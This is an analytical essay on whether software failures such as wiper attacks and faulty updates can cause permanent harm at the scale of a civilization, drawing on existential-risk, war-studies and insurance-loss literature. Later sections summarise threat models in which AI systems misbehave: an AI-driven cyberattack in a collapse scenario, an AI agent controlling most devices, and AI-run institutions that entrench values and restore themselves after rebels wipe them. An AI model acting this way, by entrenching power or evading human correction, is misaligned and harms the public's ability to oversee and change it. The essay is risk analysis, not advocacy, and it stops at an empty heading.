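# Whether Purely Digital Failures Can Be Irreversible at the Scale of a Civilization

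## What counts as purely digital, and what counts as irreversible

A purely digital failure first damages code, data or the operation of computers, and is not caused by physical destruction. Examples include a faulty update that stops airlines from checking in passengers and an attack that erases a ministry's files. A fire in a data centre doesn't count, even if it destroys the same files. Banks, hospitals, courts and land registries depend on systems that can fail in this way, though these systems are usually running again within days or weeks. The question is whether a failure that leaves every machine intact could do harm to a whole society, or to humanity, that nobody can undo.

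A backup is a spare copy of data or software that an organization keeps in case the original fails. Ransomware is malicious software that scrambles a victim's files so that they can be read again only with a secret key, for which the attackers demand money. A wiper is malicious software that destroys data outright, with no key to recover it.

Some analysts hold that people always repair purely digital failures in the end, since they can rebuild data and redeploy code on hardware that still works. Their case centers on reversibility, meaning how easily people can undo the damage from an event. Others answer that lost records, ruined institutions or an advantage seized in the confusion can outlast the outage. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they are looking at different damage. Both can be right about a payment system failure if one side calls it repaired because payments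 go through again, and the other calls it permanent because some people never got their money back.

### Four layers and four outcomes

A digital failure can damage the running service, meaning what users can do with the system at that moment. It can also damage the code, meaning the programs and their settings, or the data, meaning the records they read and write. Finally, it can damage the rights and decisions that rest on the data, such as who owns a house, who may vote, and which patient gets which drug. These rights and decisions exist outside any computer. A land registry's database, for example, is only evidence of ownership, but courts, lenders and neighbours act on it.

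European law covers these layers unevenly. The EU's cybersecurity directive, known as NIS 2, defines an incident as an event that compromises the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of network services. This definition covers service and data but not rights or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns the duty of companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, quotes this definition but also counts indirect harm, such as a bank refusing a loan because a scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant.

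People use "recovery" for four different responses to damage, which causes much of the confusion. Restoration brings back the same system or data from a surviving copy. Reconstruction rebuilds lost data from other sources, such as paper, local copies or testimony. Replacement means another organization or system takes over the function of one that is gone. Compensation pays somebody for the loss but does not undo it.

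Suppose that wiper malware erases a bank's ledger, the record of every account and payment, on a Friday night, along with the bank's online copies. The only surviving copy is on a tape from the previous Friday. Engineers reinstall the banking software from the supplier's clean version and load the tape, and by Tuesday the cards work. This restores the service and the code, but it restores the data only as they stood a week before the attack.

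That leaves a week of payments missing, say a million of them. Most involved a second party with its own records, such as another bank, a card network, or an employer with a payroll file. The bank reconstructs 980,000 payments from these records. The other 20,000 are mostly cash deposits and transfers between two of the bank's own customers, where the only remaining evidence is a paper slip or somebody's word. Some customers swear they made payments that the named recipients swear they never received. After some months the bank stops trying to find out who is right and settles with both, which is compensation. If the bank had collapsed instead, a competitor might have taken over its accounts, which would have been replacement. Everyone would have had a working bank again, but nobody would have known any more about the disputed payments.

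Restoring the bank's records from tape could not undo the decisions people made when payments failed. A couple's deposit on a house did not arrive in time, and the seller took another offer. A small firm missed its payroll and lost half its staff. The bank can pay the couple damages, but a court could give them the house only by wronging the new owners, who bought it in good faith.

So the engineers can be right on Tuesday that the system is up, even if the couple can truthfully say a year later that nobody repaired anything. The numbers in this example are invented and prove nothing about real banks, but the example shows what each side has to explain. The damage shrank at every step, from a whole ledger to a week of payments to 20,000 disputes, because other people held other records. Anyone who expects lasting harm on a large scale has to explain why the damage would stop shrinking, for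 instance because of a shared cause of failure, meaning one fault, credential or location that can destroy several copies at once. Those who expect full repair have to say which layer they think would be repaired.

### Two meanings of irreversible

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) begins *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* by observing that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how one describes it, and any act does if it is described narrowly enough. By that standard, the bank's outage was irreversible before the engineers started work, since nobody can give the customers their weekend back. *Irreversible Loss* (2022), a philosophical chapter, responds to the objection that this makes the concept empty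 by proposing a conception of irreversibility that avoids the problem.

Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two ideas in mind. The first, from environmental economics, is the loss of options. If loggers clear a redwood forest today, nobody can decide next year, with better information, to keep it. When costs and benefits are uncertain, more knowledge is likely to come, and one of the choices cannot be undone, it is worth paying extra to keep the choice open. The second, from environmental ethics, is a loss that nothing else can make up for, such as the extinction of a species of tiger, which no sum of money can replace. Sunstein adds that such goods are not infinitely valuable, and that people trade them off all the time.

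Both ideas apply to computers, but they cover different harms. The idea of a loss without a substitute separates losses that compensation can repair from those it can't. Money is easy to replace, so a customer who receives the disputed sum plus interest has probably lost very little. Compensation can't replace the only record of a person's parentage or of a village's claim to its land. The idea of closed options covers harms that take away people's future choices. A bank that hurries to reuse its erased disks may restore service sooner but overwrite the traces from which specialists could have recovered the missing week. It would then have avoided a reversible loss, some days of service, by causing an irreversible one. The same idea covers entrenchment, where an actor uses a failure to gain a position that others later cannot remove, even if every record survives.

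Sunstein suggests that reversible and irreversible may be ends of a continuum, so the useful question is what it would take to undo the harm. Irreversible therefore means here that no realistic effort could undo the loss, even if physics allows it. A later article, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2017), adds that sometimes people can do something to restore the earlier state, but it is not enough, or outsiders can never know whether it is. With the bank's disputed payments, for example, a clerk can always enter a figure, but no one can check whether it is right.

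### How long is permanent?

Whether a loss is irreversible depends on the period considered. A loss that takes eighty years to repair is permanent for the people who live through it, but a historian writing two centuries later may call it a setback. Both descriptions are correct, so an argument about whether harm is "always eventually" repaired can't be settled until someone specifies the period.

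The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls a changed state irreversible "on a given time scale" if natural recovery takes significantly longer than the change itself took, according to a definition quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014). A definition for digital failures should also specify a time scale, but the rest of the climate definition is not much use here. Erased data do not recover naturally, and comparing how long damage and repair take would make nearly every cyberattack irreversible, because wiper malware can do damage in minutes that takes weeks to repair.

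The European Commission's draft lists five things to consider when judging whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible. Four concern physical damage of some kind, including the loss of a critical node, such as a power substation, that takes years to replace, and the loss of a satellite whose replacement typically takes years. The other is the loss or corruption of essential records, such as patient data, civil registries and financial transactions, "that cannot be reliably restored or reconstructed". Under the draft, then, a loss of data alone could qualify. But the draft is for a reporting rule for companies, and a harm can be irreversible in its sense without mattering much to the course of a society.

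### Permanent loss for humanity as a whole

The most demanding definitions come from philosophers who study existential risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom classifies risks by scope, from a single person through a region and the whole world to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable to crushing. Existential risks are crushing and affect nearly all future generations. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. Ord deliberately excludes a new dark age, however terrible, if humanity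 could recover from it.

Neither definition mentions machines. Ord distinguishes three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and a dystopia in which civilization is intact but locked into a terrible form. Every data centre could still be working in such a dystopia. This is lock-in, a state of society that sustains itself so that later people cannot change it. The definitions therefore don't rule out a purely digital existential catastrophe, but they give no reason to expect one either. Bostrom notes that one might expect people to rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so a plausible account of permanent collapse must explain why recovery would not occur. An account of permanent collapse caused by a software failure surely needs the same explanation.

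"Permanent" is also hard to apply at this scale. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, so on Bostrom's wording it seems that no existential catastrophe took place. That is odd, because everyone had the strongest reason to prevent the takeover. The paper instead defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. If a future worth 100 had a 90 percent chance before the takeover and a 5 percent chance after it, and the alternative is worth nothing, expected value falls from 90 to 5. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe even if people later escape, and the escape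 counts as a separate piece of very good fortune.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that if a catastrophe has to turn out permanent to count as one, people who live just after a takeover cannot be certain that they have seen one. Much smaller events raise a similar problem. Under the Commission's draft, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption, and must file an initial report even if it cannot yet tell whether the disruption is irreversible. Historians can check whether an event long past was permanent, but the permanence of a recent or imagined event can only be predicted.

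### Three tests

Three tests sort the cases: was the cause digital, was the scale civilizational, and was the loss permanent?

The test of cause is applied to the first damage. To trace later harm back to that damage, we can use the rule in the Commission's draft, under which an incident is causal if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. This rule works well for the bank but less well for a society that was already failing. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions from AI weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. If that shock were a software failure, it would count as a cause under the rule, but so would many of the earlier disruptions. Deaths during a long hospital outage are also hard to classify,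 because a digital failure caused physical harm.

A failure is civilizational in scale if it is large enough to alter the long-run course of a whole society or of humanity, rather than only one firm, sector or state service. A dark age of three centuries would easily meet this threshold, which is lower than Bostrom's or Ord's. Scale is tested separately from permanence because permanent harm can be trivial, as in Sunstein's example of losing a wisdom tooth.

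The test of permanence requires specifying exactly what nobody can undo and over what period. The bank case passes the test of cause but fails the test of scale. Whether it passes the test of permanence depends on the layer, since the service was back in four days but the couple will never get that house.

Few real events come close to passing all three tests. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from cases that fail one. A fire in a paper archive fails the test of cause, but it can still be evidence of how well people rebuild records when the originals are gone.

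## The case that software failures are always repaired

The analysts who come closest to saying that people always repair software failures mostly study war or insurance. Many were responding to predictions of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack over the internet that would cripple a country. They argue that digital damage is much easier to undo than physical damage, so even a very large attack would cause weeks of disruption rather than a turning point. This claim about degree is more modest than "always" and easier to defend.

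### How digital repair works

Suppose malware wipes one power company's control computers in the same week that a hurricane knocks down a neighbouring company's lines. Each outage leaves a million people without power, but the two companies face very different repairs.

The first company has lost programs and records stored on disks. These cost almost nothing to copy, so the company can keep several spares in different places. Even if it kept no copies of its programs, the firm that sold them probably still has the originals. To protect itself in the same way, the neighbour would need a second set of poles and transformers, which would cost about as much as the first.

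Malware usually changes what a computer does without breaking it, so engineers can erase the computer and load clean software. They don't have to wait for replacement parts to be built and delivered. The engineers are also alive and within reach, which isn't always true after an earthquake or a bombing, and they remember how the system should run.

Physical damage can also be harder to reach than software damage. Hurricane Ida left tens of thousands of separate places to repair in the United States in 2021, and Tom Johansmeyer (2025) points out in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* that crews may have to clear debris before they can get to them. A control room whose computers have been wiped is a single site with no debris to clear. If the same malware has hit a thousand companies, somebody can work out the fix and the rest can copy it, so the repair can spread almost as easily as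 the attack did.

The company can also reopen before it has restored everything. Running with reduced operations gives it more time to finish and limits its losses.

Each of these advantages can fail. A company may have no spare copies, or may keep them where the same malware can reach them, and a fix takes a lot of work to spread if somebody has to visit every broken machine. But several advantages would probably have to fail together before a digital disaster took as long to repair as the damage from an ordinary hurricane.

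### Damage that opens a window

The political scientist Erik Gartzke built an argument about war on this difference in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). In his account, states use force either to hurt an enemy until it gives way or to take what they want and hold it, and both require effects that last. Shutting down power grids, closing airports or cutting communications could be tremendously costly, but Gartzke expects the victim to fix most such damage quickly and at modest expense. The victim cannot recover what it lost in the meantime, even by surrendering, so those losses give it little reason to surrender.

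Threats of cyberattack work badly too. To be believed, an attacker has to prove that it can get into the victim's systems, and the proof shows the victim which hole to close. Stealth aircraft make a better threat, because an enemy that knows about them still can't do much to stop them.

Gartzke's main illustration is Pearl Harbor. In 1941 Japan hoped to weaken the US fleet for long enough to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia and fortify its gains. Gartzke supposes that Japan's planes had instead carried bombs that could only disable a ship for hours, days or possibly weeks. Japan would have brought total war on itself for almost nothing, and its leaders would almost certainly have preferred not to attack. A cyberattack is like a raid with those bombs. Its effects are temporary unless the attacker follows up by other means, usually an army, before the victim recovers.

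This is a good reason to doubt that a hostile state would try to ruin a strong country with software alone, but it is weaker evidence about repair. Gartzke assumes that most of the damage would be temporary, and the examples are all services. The argument about motives also doesn't cover accidents, such as a faulty update, which can happen without anyone gaining from them. In a later policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Making Sense of Cyberwar* (2014), Gartzke allows that permanent harm over the internet, if it were possible, might weaken an opponent and give a motive for attack.

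Gartzke mostly has armies in mind for the follow-up, but the 2013 article also allows for an attacker who permanently weakens an enemy "in some other way". A faction inside the country could presumably also act before the damage is repaired.

### Economies that work around damage

In *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes that there has never been a catastrophic cyberattack, despite some 25 years of predictions. Several of his reasons concern whether anyone would try: most groups lack the skill, criminals see no money in it, and the states that could do it fear retaliation.

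Modern economies are robust because they contain many separate targets, set up in different ways, and because people compensate for damage and quickly rebuild. Lewis treats the 2003 blackout in the eastern United States as the model for an attack on the grid, and power was back in a few days.

Lewis's confidence comes partly from defining a catastrophe as an event that must involve large-scale casualties and destruction. An attack that erased every civil registry in a country without hurting anyone would not qualify. Lewis also wrote that no cyberattack had ever killed anybody, but deaths have since been linked to attacks on hospitals.

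Lewis draws historical support from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), which assessed the effects of Allied bombing on Germany. On Lewis's reading, planners before the war had expected bombing to break civilian morale and production, but resistance hardened and factories went back to work. An economy that can recover from bombing should surely also recover from malware, which leaves the factories standing.

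That inference is fair but incomplete. German arms production rose under the bombing until the middle of 1944, then collapsed after the bombers concentrated on oil plants and railways. *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009), Air & Space Forces Magazine's introduction to a reprint of the Survey's report, has a title that is hard to reconcile with Lewis's lesson. The Germans could repair damage faster than the Allies could inflict it as long as they had fuel and transport. The bombing of Germany is therefore good evidence that economies recover from scattered attacks, but not that they would withstand a long campaign against the few things on which every repair depends.

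In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat resilience as something a society has to build. They argue that governments should prepare to limit and absorb harm from AI rather than rely on keeping the technology out of most people's hands. They adopt a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm while keeping its core values and functions. By that definition, a society can be resilient without recovering everything it lost.

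Their second essay, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), describes how computer security got through an earlier crisis. Worms, malicious programs that copy themselves between computers, caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. In response, software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested code automatically, got better at patching, and paid outsiders to report flaws. The defence did not rely on restricting access to computers or the internet.

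Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this was not painless and that attackers had the upper hand for a while. They also warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies still have weak defences, and call the US government's efforts on resilience underwhelming. Their case that people can repair what fails therefore depends on somebody having paid for the means of repair beforehand.

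### Blackouts, a pipeline and a hurricane

Johansmeyer, who has spent much of his career estimating disaster losses for the insurance industry, has done the most to quantify the argument. *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) compares two blackouts. In 2015 a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid cut off 230,000 people for up to six hours. In 2021 Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week. The storm destroyed more than 22,000 poles, 26,000 spans of wire and 5,261 transformers, which crews had to replace one by one. Johansmeyer concludes that the speed and ease of digital repair seem to limit how much a cyberattack can cost.

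The damage from deliberate cyberattacks can also be repaired. *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (Johansmeyer, 2023) places cyberattacks at the easily reversed end of a spectrum, nuclear attacks at the other end, and bombs and missiles in between. In May 2021 the ransomware gang DarkSide shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US east coast. Drivers bought fuel in a panic, but the pipeline was working again after five days, and the insured loss was only about $10 million. In March 2022 a missile hit the Syvash wind farm in Ukraine, and the wind farm was still out of action nine months later.

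Neither pair cleanly isolates the ease of repair. Colonial paid the ransom, and DarkSide then helped undo the damage, as Johansmeyer acknowledges. Syvash lay in occupied territory, so its owners could not have repaired it even if the job had been simple. The blackout caused by the attack in Ukraine was much smaller than the one caused by Ida, so it doesn't show how long a larger blackout from an attack would have lasted.

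Johansmeyer could better answer the point about ransoms with two attacks from 2017. WannaCry was ransomware that reached about 150 countries, and NotPetya was a wiper disguised as ransomware that reached at least 65. Victims had to recover from both without the attackers' help, and most could operate again within weeks.

More fundamentally, these comparisons don't show that digital damage is never permanent. They measure the speed and expense of repair in cases where both digital and physical repair were possible. Louisiana, for example, also got its power back. In these cases, digital repair was usually faster.

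### Twenty-four cyber catastrophes

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) extends the argument from a few cases to a dataset of twenty-four cyber catastrophes since 1998. Johansmeyer defines a cyber catastrophe as an event with many victims and at least $800 million in economic loss, in 2025 dollars. Most are attacks, but the list includes the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company crashed computers around the world.

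| Period | Events | Total loss (2025 dollars) | Costliest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | $293 billion | SoBig, $73 billion |
| 2005–2014 | 4 | $40 billion | StormWorm, $17.5 billion |
| 2015–2024 | 6 | $24 billion | NotPetya, $13 billion |

The table is based on losses for individual events, which add up to about $356 billion. Johansmeyer's totals for four categories of event add up to about $378 billion. The lower figure fits the averages and percentages in the rest of the paper. The gap is about 6 percent in each of the three large categories, so the category totals may mistakenly include two extra years of inflation.

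Both totals are small compared with losses from natural disasters, which cost about $320 billion in 2024 alone. The worst year for cyber catastrophes, 2003, cost a little over $130 billion, and no event since 2009 has reached the dataset's average of $14.8 billion. Johansmeyer infers that economies can absorb these losses and that the digital world has become safer as it has matured.

Johansmeyer explains at length that the underlying numbers are uncertain. He had 93 estimates from 20 sources. Ten of the events have only one estimate, or several identical ones that may have been copied from the same original. The sources that cover the most events are popular lists of history's worst computer viruses. For the earliest event, the Chernobyl virus of 1998, the only range he could find was $250 million to "several billion". He chose $1 billion and admits this is close to guesswork.

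The three costliest events, SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, make up about half of the total. In each case Johansmeyer chose a high figure partly because it matched one from Mi2g, a security firm that other experts accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism.

Johansmeyer replies that exaggeration would not hurt the argument, since the true losses would be even smaller. That is right about total losses, but not necessarily about their decline over time, because the doubtful high figures are mostly early ones and he chose low estimates for two recent events. Two analytics firms estimated the cost of the CrowdStrike outage, Parametrix at $5.4 billion and Cyence at $1.7 billion, and he used Cyence's figure. He had already argued in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* (2024) that the higher figure was unrealistic because it would make the outage costlier than WannaCry.

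Published estimates of the losses from the 2023 mass theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit ran from $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion. They were calculated by multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard $165 per record. Johansmeyer noticed that losses that large would have cost one small reinsurer nearly 80 percent of a year's premiums, and after talking to insurers he used $1 billion instead.

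These choices are sensible, but they all make the decline look steeper. If we use the lowest published figures for SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, and the highest for CrowdStrike and MOVEit, the total for 1998–2004 falls to about $193 billion and the total for 2015–2024 rises to about $42 billion. The earlier total is still larger, but the ratio drops from more than twelve to one to less than five to one. It would shrink further with the RAND Corporation's upper estimate for NotPetya, $57 billion, which Johansmeyer rejects as an outlier.

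The decline may also have little to do with repair, because better patching stops attacks before they do any damage that needs repairing.

A larger limitation, for the question of permanence, is that the dataset measures cost, not whether the damage can be repaired. If an attacker erased the only land records of a small country, the dataset would leave the attack out because it had a single victim, just as it leaves out the breach of the credit bureau Equifax. The cost might not reach $800 million either. The dataset lists MOVEit as one of the least costly events, even though nobody can make the stolen personal data secret again.

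### The $3.5 trillion scenario

The most quoted number on the other side comes from a hypothetical scenario that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies in October 2023. In the scenario, an attack on a major payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the modeled losses ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, depending on severity.

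Johansmeyer finds a loss this large hard to believe. It would be about ten times all the losses in the 2026 dataset combined, and he puts it at more than 80 percent of what natural disasters cost the world over 23 years. Guarding against such an event also takes money away from guarding against more likely ones. In the 2026 paper he adds that modellers have so little data on past events that they must rely mostly on extrapolation.

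The best reply is that a 27-year record could easily miss an event as rare as this scenario. The researchers did not think it likely and gave it roughly a 3.3 percent chance, or one in thirty years, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* (2023).

The two sides also measure different things. Lloyd's counts lost GDP, the value of everything that economies produce, across 107 countries. Johansmeyer collects published estimates, some of which are narrow. For the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American medical providers, he uses $1.6 billion, the top of the range that its owner, UnitedHealth, expected to lose. That figure leaves out the losses of clinics that could not get paid. The attack is probably the event on his list most like the Lloyd's scenario, but his dataset seems to omit the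 kind of loss that makes the scenario so expensive.

The reply answers the charge that the scenario is absurd, but it gives little support to the view that the harm would be permanent. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so $3.5 trillion over five years is less than 1 percent of output over that period. Lloyd's *Systemic risk* explains that the researchers also set out to forecast recovery, along with impact and cost. Both sides are arguing about how much the failure would cost, and neither has modelled a permanent loss.

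### Which layers come back

The evidence supports the skeptics on running services and code. In the digital cases for which Johansmeyer gives the length of the outage, outages lasted from hours to weeks, even when the attackers gave no help with recovery. None of these cases suggests that a working computer has to stay useless for long.

Most of the advantages of digital repair don't apply to data. Engineers can rewrite a lost program if they know what it was for, or buy another, but they can't work out lost payment records from general principles, even with working hardware, surviving staff and clear roads. A copy of the records would help, but only if somebody made one and the failure didn't reach it.

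None of these authors counted the records that people never recovered. Narayanan and Kapoor give a loss of data as an example of an accident that might bring down civilization. They imagine an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts through software tools with little human direction, that controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves. They consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself, which is one reason they want control spread widely.

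The case is weakest for rights and decisions that depend on data. Losses during an outage are sunk. Gartzke uses this to explain why a victim would not surrender, but it also means that the victim never recovers what it lost. Johansmeyer acknowledges that a perfect recovery is difficult and in some cases impossible, but writes that an organization can function without one.

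## The case that lasting harm does not need broken machines

People who expect lasting harm can accept most of what the skeptics say about repair. They can agree that the machines and the software usually come back, and still think that a failure could leave a society permanently worse off. Most of them write about AI rather than cyberattacks, and none of them makes the whole argument alone. It has four premises:

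1. Repair restores systems. After a digital failure, people can usually get services and code running again.
2. The course of a society also depends on its records, its institutions and the distribution of power.
3. A failure can change these before repair is complete, and restoring the systems does not change them back.
4. Some of these changes sustain themselves.

If all four are true, a failure that leaves every machine intact could still do lasting harm.

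Suppose malware wipes a country's voter roll three days before an election. The president postpones the vote and governs by decree in the meantime. A week later, engineers restore the complete roll from a backup. By then the president has replaced the election commission and two of the judges who could have ordered a new date, and the new commission keeps giving reasons to delay the election even though the roll has been restored.

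An institution can also fail because of what people believe about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a classic example from sociology in which customers believe that a bank is about to go bankrupt, so they all withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if its finances were sound. An outage that blocked withdrawals for a few days could start such a belief, and the bank might no longer exist by the time engineers had fully restored its records.

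Both examples are hypothetical. Hardly anyone would dispute that records, institutions and power matter, but the other premises need evidence.

| Premise | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Repair restores systems | Does a long digital outage stay digital? Do AI agents make past repairs a poor guide? |
| 2. Records, institutions and power also matter | Little disputed |
| 3. A failure can change these before repair is complete | Can people rebuild lost or corrupted records? Do institutions destroyed by a digital failure come back? |
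| 4. Some of these changes sustain themselves | Can those who gain from a failure keep what they gained? |

How much a record without a catastrophe can prove is a further question, and it bears on the whole argument.

The argument also has a gap. Evidence for each premise separately would not be enough, because the change that a failure causes has to be the same change that sustains itself, and it has to be large. A failure can easily destroy records, but most lost records don't alter the course of a society. Someone who seizes a government can alter that course for decades, but it is much less obvious that a software failure could put anyone in power.

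Changes also last for different reasons. An erased record stays lost with no further effort, but the president has to keep defending a position that others want to take.

### Why repair might stop working

Some authors doubt even the skeptics' premise. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that an urn with no black balls could still be dangerous. Useful inventions build on one another, so as they accumulate, each system depends on more of the others.

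Manheim illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose a system needs all of its N components, and each component i has a chance Fᵢ of failing in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that the whole system fails is then

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

If each component has a 1 percent chance of failing, a system with ten components has about a 10 percent chance, and a system with a hundred has about a 63 percent chance.

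Farming, for example, depends on more components than it used to. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could often borrow from a neighbour when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized chips and software that runs on distant servers. Manheim suggests that if those servers went down, a dairy farmer might not know what supplies the farm had or what to order, and could be left unable to feed the cows.

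The model assumes that a failed component has no substitute, which skeptics such as Lewis deny. If each of the hundred components has a spare that fails independently, also with a 1 percent chance, the system's chance of failure drops from 63 percent to about 1 percent. If whatever breaks a component always breaks its spare too, the chance goes back to 63 percent. Much of the disagreement between Manheim and the skeptics is therefore about how many spares would fail from the same cause as the components they back up.

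Manheim gives some reasons to expect many firms to depend on the same suppliers and software. Firms tend to outsource to the cheapest supplier, which is often the same one, and a few operating systems run most of the world's computers. A firm also can't lose more than its own existence, so it has too little reason to pay to protect everyone else from its collapse.

Going back to an earlier system also gets harder with time. People scrap old equipment, and the workers who knew the old methods leave. Software is easier to bring back, but an old program may not run on a new operating system, and an old operating system may lack drivers for new hardware. A flaw can go unnoticed for years, so people may discover it only four or five versions after the last safe one. This limits repair mainly when the last safe version is many years old. A company can usually still load last week's software, but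 that won't help if last week's version has the same flaw.

Manheim hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the chance of a shock large enough to cause complete collapse approaches 100%. Manheim writes that the hypothesis would fail if any of three assumptions were false: that at least one critical system keeps gaining efficiency at the expense of resilience, that economic growth doesn't make resources so abundant that robustness becomes cheap, and that some weaknesses stay hard to find. Manheim does not claim to have established these assumptions and offers no case of a civilization that collapsed in this way.

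Manheim also concedes that modern computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults. The engineers planned for the faults they expected, so an unexpected one could still bring the networks down. Even so, the concession makes it harder to use the hypothesis to argue that digital failures are especially dangerous.

Kasirzadeh worries more about the people who would have to make the repairs. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis, in which small disruptions from AI add up to a collapse, with a thought experiment set in 2040. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fabricated video and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. The world economy has split into rival blocs led by the United States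 and China.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In a healthier society, the same attack might cause the kind of blackout the skeptics describe, with power back in hours or days. The engineers in Kasirzadeh's scenario presumably still know how to restart a grid, but they no longer have the conditions they need to do it. If that is possible, past repairs were easy partly because of the societies in which they took place.

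Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries while the underlying weakness grows. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with a long run of successful repairs, which makes it hard to test before it is too late.

The scenario is a hypothetical argument that such harm is possible, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to develop it further. Its weakest step is from severe harm to permanent harm. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection explains why trouble would spread widely, but not why the survivors could never recover. The pandemic is also a poor example of permanence, since most of the trade and travel it interrupted came back.

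### Why a change might last

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a more detailed account of how harm could become permanent without anything breaking. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. Even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order.

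If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work, competition will push companies and governments to use them. People will then lose the influence they had because their work was needed, and the influence they exert deliberately, such as by voting, will weaken too. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, much as governments that rely on oil revenue can ignore their citizens.

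The argument that this would last is based on history. Past societies could become terrible very quickly, but they still relied on people, so people kept some influence and a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. AI could remove this limit by ending that reliance.

Trying to fix one part of the problem could also make another part worse. If a government shares out the wealth that AI produces to support people who have lost their wages, those people will depend on it for their income. The government will no longer need their taxes, so it can ignore them more easily.

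This is a real mechanism by which some changes could sustain themselves. But the paper argues from incentives, with historical comparisons such as the oil states, and has no case of a society that lost its influence to machines. It acknowledges that nobody has seen a society that doesn't rely on human labour, and it also says that people can still intervene.

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, which can stall or reverse the trends.

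The objection is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it had any effect. Countries that held back might also fall behind those that didn't. These are good reasons to expect resistance to become harder, but the loss would be permanent only if resistance kept failing for as long as anyone tried it.

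Opposition doesn't guarantee recovery either. Jedlička thinks conflict over AI could itself be a major disruption and allows that a single catastrophic event can permanently alter a society's course.

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can, would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values perfectly, far into the future. They argue that it would also make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursued those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

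Human institutions drift partly because officials retire and their successors want different things. An AI official need not retire, and its owners could compare each copy with the original to detect changes. The ease of copying software, which leads skeptics to expect digital damage to be temporary, would also help a regime that ran on software survive. If rebels wiped its computers, it might restore itself from a backup within a week.

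The argument is about whether such an institution could be built, not whether anyone will build one, and no institution today comes close. Somebody would first need enough power to set one up and protect it, and a digital failure is only one of many ways they could gain that power.

### Two routes to a permanent loss

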